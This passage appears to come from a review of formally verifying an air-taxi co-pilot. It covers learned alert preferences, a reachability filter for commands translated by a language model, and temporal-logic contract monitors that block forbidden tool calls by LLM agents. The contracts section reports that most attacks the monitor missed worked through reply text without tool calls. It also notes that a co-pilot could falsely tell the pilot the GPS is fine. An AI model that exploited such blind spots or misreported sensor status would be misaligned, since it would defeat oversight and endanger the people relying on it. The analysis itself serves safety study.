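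This monitor is much simpler than a co-pilot because it classifies the present readings and doesn't have to wait for anyone's answer. Rashid's proofs also don't cover the software that acquires the sensor readings or the choice of safety limits. If the stopping distance were set to 10 centimetres, the robot could hit someone even though the proofs were correct.

### A co-pilot that learns alert preferences

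The 2021 co-pilot's rules stay the same during a flight. The version by Ganeriwala and colleagues learns when to raise alerts about errors at levels 1 and 2, which fall between the normal and most serious ranges. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts its choices in response to rewards.

Each training trial introduced a random sensor error, and the co-pilot either raised an alert or stayed quiet. A script stood in for the pilot. The co-pilot received a reward of +1 if its choice matched the scripted preference and −1 if it did not. Neogi and colleagues report that after about 35 of the 50 trials, the value of raising an alert settled near 1.70 and the value of staying quiet near −1.60.

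Values that have stabilized may still be wrong. The outcome depended on the starting values, and Neogi and colleagues warn that other rules of thumb for ending the training may lead to different final thresholds. They call the decision to stop "more an art than a science". A real pilot is also less consistent than a script, and may reject an alert on a clear morning but want the same alert at night.

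The published results also make it hard to tell how well the co-pilot learned. Ganeriwala and colleagues list a pilot who wants warnings about the GPS at error level 1 but not level 2, about the Lidar at both levels, and about the inertial unit at neither. Elsewhere they say the scripted pilot wanted a warning whenever the error reached level 2, the larger error. They also report a score of 0.95 in favour of warning about low-level errors in the inertial unit, which fits neither description. The labels may refer to something else, but as published, the figures don't support the conclusion that the co-pilot matched its pilot.

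In service, an accepted alert would earn a reward and a rejected one a penalty. The script could also penalise the co-pilot for staying quiet when it should have raised an alert, but with a real pilot a missed alert would bring no penalty, because there would be nothing to reject. Unless the co-pilot occasionally tries an alert it expects the pilot to reject, a mistaken preference for silence could last indefinitely. This may also explain part of the sensitivity to starting values, if some of them give the co-pilot that preference from the start.

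Davis reports that, after adding a learning function for early warnings, the project proved each requirement again for the new system. This is useful, but the requirements cover matters such as when the team changes sensors. They don't cover whether the learned preferences are wise or whether training always leads to the same outcome. The later architecture model omits the learning.

Leaving the co-pilot's learning out of the model can be a strength. The co-pilot must raise an alert for every error in the most serious range, so a proof about that range holds whatever the co-pilot has learned about other errors. An engineer could go further with a loose model, like the one for the learned handover threshold, in which the co-pilot may or may not raise an alert for any error at levels 1 and 2. The proof would then guarantee nothing about those two levels, and a GPS with a level 2 error could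 guide the aircraft all the way to the landing pad without an alert.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* (Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues), proposes that a Soar agent learn offline and receive new rules only after they have been verified. The proof then covers the rules used in flight, but the co-pilot can't adapt until the next update. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes verifying an agent's behaviour as it learns, which would let the co-pilot adapt without waiting for an update.

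Frequent updates would require a reliable automatic translator. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) plan a compiler that would produce both a working agent and a nuXmv model from one description. So far they have translated three small models by hand, which they found tedious and error-prone, and they have not run the model checker on them. They leave learning for a later stage.

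### Commands that pass through a language model

A language model could let a pilot instruct the co-pilot in ordinary words. The formal requirement would then not exist until the flight, so nobody could check it beforehand. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that tests each instruction before the vehicle acts on it.

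The language model translates a written command into *signal temporal logic*, which adds time limits to temporal logic. For example, F<sub>[0,30]</sub> g₁ means the vehicle reaches goal 1 within 30 seconds. The filter splits the formula into parts and applies *reachability analysis* to each. It works backwards from the goal to calculate every starting position from which the vehicle can satisfy that part in time, even against disturbances such as wind. If the vehicle is outside this set for any part, the filter rejects the command, and the language model explains to the operator which part is impossible. Otherwise a planner calculates a route.

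In the first of three experiments, a simulated school bus had to visit three places between 8:30 and 9:00. A school zone closed until 9:00 blocked the only way to one of them. ChatGPT-4o judged the trip feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave inconclusive answers. The filter correctly rejected the formulas from all three models. These models are now old, so their answers are weak evidence about current ones, but the filter's calculation doesn't depend on how well the language model reasons about routes.

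The second experiment used a small drone that had to reach two goals within 30 seconds while avoiding obstacles. The filter accepted the command and the drone flew the route. When the researchers changed the formula to require the drone to be in two separate areas at once, the filter identified the part they had changed. Splitting the formula also cut the planning time from 286 seconds to 41. In a third experiment, with 100 runs for each version, the average planning time fell from 54 seconds to between 24 and 29. Even the faster times would be too long for many decisions during an approach.

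Choi and colleagues admit that the parts of a command may be feasible separately but not together. Suppose a drone flies at up to 1 metre per second and has 30 seconds to visit one place 20 metres to the west and another 20 metres to the east. It can reach either in 20 seconds, so both parts pass the filter. Visiting both takes 60 seconds, because the drone has to fly 20 metres one way and 40 metres back. The planner works with the whole formula and should find no route, so the drone wouldn't attempt the trip. But the filter couldn't give the operator the explanation it is supposed to provide, because no single part is at fault.

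The filter can also reject feasible commands. For example, it may simplify "stay out of the area until you reach the goal" to "stay out of the area, and reach the goal". If the next goal lies inside that area, the original command is feasible but the simplified one isn't.

The filter checks whether the vehicle can physically do what the formula requires. It doesn't check whether the formula means what the person said, and in the experiments some formulas didn't. Construction on the bus route was due to start the next day, yet ChatGPT-4o's formula kept the bus out of the construction zone for the first 26 time steps. In the drone experiment, the operator said not to enter an area before reaching goal 1. The formula required the drone, at every moment, to stay out until it next reached goal 1, which keeps it out even after its first visit. The filter accepted that formula, and the drone obeyed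 a stricter rule than the operator had given. The mistake was harmless, but a formula that was too loose would allow something the operator had forbidden, and the filter would accept it just as easily if the route was feasible.

The filter also doesn't verify anything about the pilot's behaviour. The person gives a command and, if the filter rejects it, receives an explanation. The model doesn't represent whether the person notices the explanation, understands it or answers in time, so the filter can't replace the kind of team proof that property 8 needs.

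### Checking contracts during operation

A contract can also serve as a monitor. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a language-model agent each time it tries to use an external tool, such as a payment system. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo write contracts in temporal logic and convert them into small state machines that follow the agent's actions. The monitor blocks any proposed action that would permanently break a guarantee. One contract forbids refunds before approval and limits them to $42, so the monitor blocks a $50 refund even after approval.

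They tested this on customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. Without supervision, the agent handled 32 per cent of the forbidden requests safely. With the contracts, it handled 98 per cent safely, and its success rate on permitted requests fell only from 91 to 90 per cent. A second language model acting as a guard was equally safe but blocked so much that that success rate fell to 24 per cent. The contracts added a median of 0.135 seconds per task.

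The monitor reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee. For the air taxi, the assumption could be that the pilot answers within 5 seconds, and the guarantee could be that the co-pilot changes sensors only with the pilot's agreement. If the pilot stays silent, the monitor would report that the assumption has failed and that the co-pilot has not broken its guarantee. This would be valuable to an investigator, but the aircraft would still be using the bad sensor.

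Deadlines matter here too, because a monitor can detect during flight that the pilot has not answered within 5 seconds, but no finite wait can refute "the pilot eventually answers". Xiao and colleagues therefore check requirements without a deadline when the session ends, which is too late for a landing aircraft.

Blocking an action is also safer in customer service than in flight. Refusing a refund leaves the customer waiting, but blocking a turn may leave an aircraft heading for an obstacle, so every contract for a co-pilot needs a safe action to substitute. However, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents, found that developers most commonly handled a violation by having the system notify the human operator. If the violation arose because the pilot didn't answer an alert, another alert is unlikely to help.

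Finally, the monitor can check only what passes through it. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on language-model agents, 82 per cent of the attacks that the contracts missed involved no harmful tool call. Some worked through the text of the agent's reply. Similarly, a co-pilot can wrongly tell the pilot that the GPS is fine without making a tool call, and the pilot may act on that information.

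### Evidence that would close the gap

Different evidence would support each link between the proof and the aircraft.

| Link | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| From the contract to the program | A proof that the program satisfies the contract itself, including its timing, and not a near equivalent |
| From the program to its model | Many runs in which the Soar program and the nuXmv model receive the same inputs and take the same actions, especially when several rules apply |
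| From training to service | Trials with real pilots in which researchers also count the alerts that the co-pilot should have raised |
| From the command to the formula | Real pilots' commands, with formulas that experts wrote without seeing the language model's versions |
| From the assumptions to the flight | Records of every failed assumption, including late and missing answers |

For the fourth link, researchers could use a solver to search for a run that satisfies one formula but not the other. Such a run would show how the language model had misread the command. In the construction zone example, a bus would drive through the zone at 8:35, which the operator's command allows but the model's formula forbids. Counting these disagreements over a large set of commands would give an error rate for translation, which none of the drone and bus experiments measured.

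The program and its model need the same kind of comparison after every update. As in the test for late answers, about 3,000 randomly chosen runs without a disagreement would be enough to put the disagreement rate below one in a thousand. The runs would have to resemble real flights and should include the Java calculations, because an error there reaches the pilot even if every Soar rule is correct.
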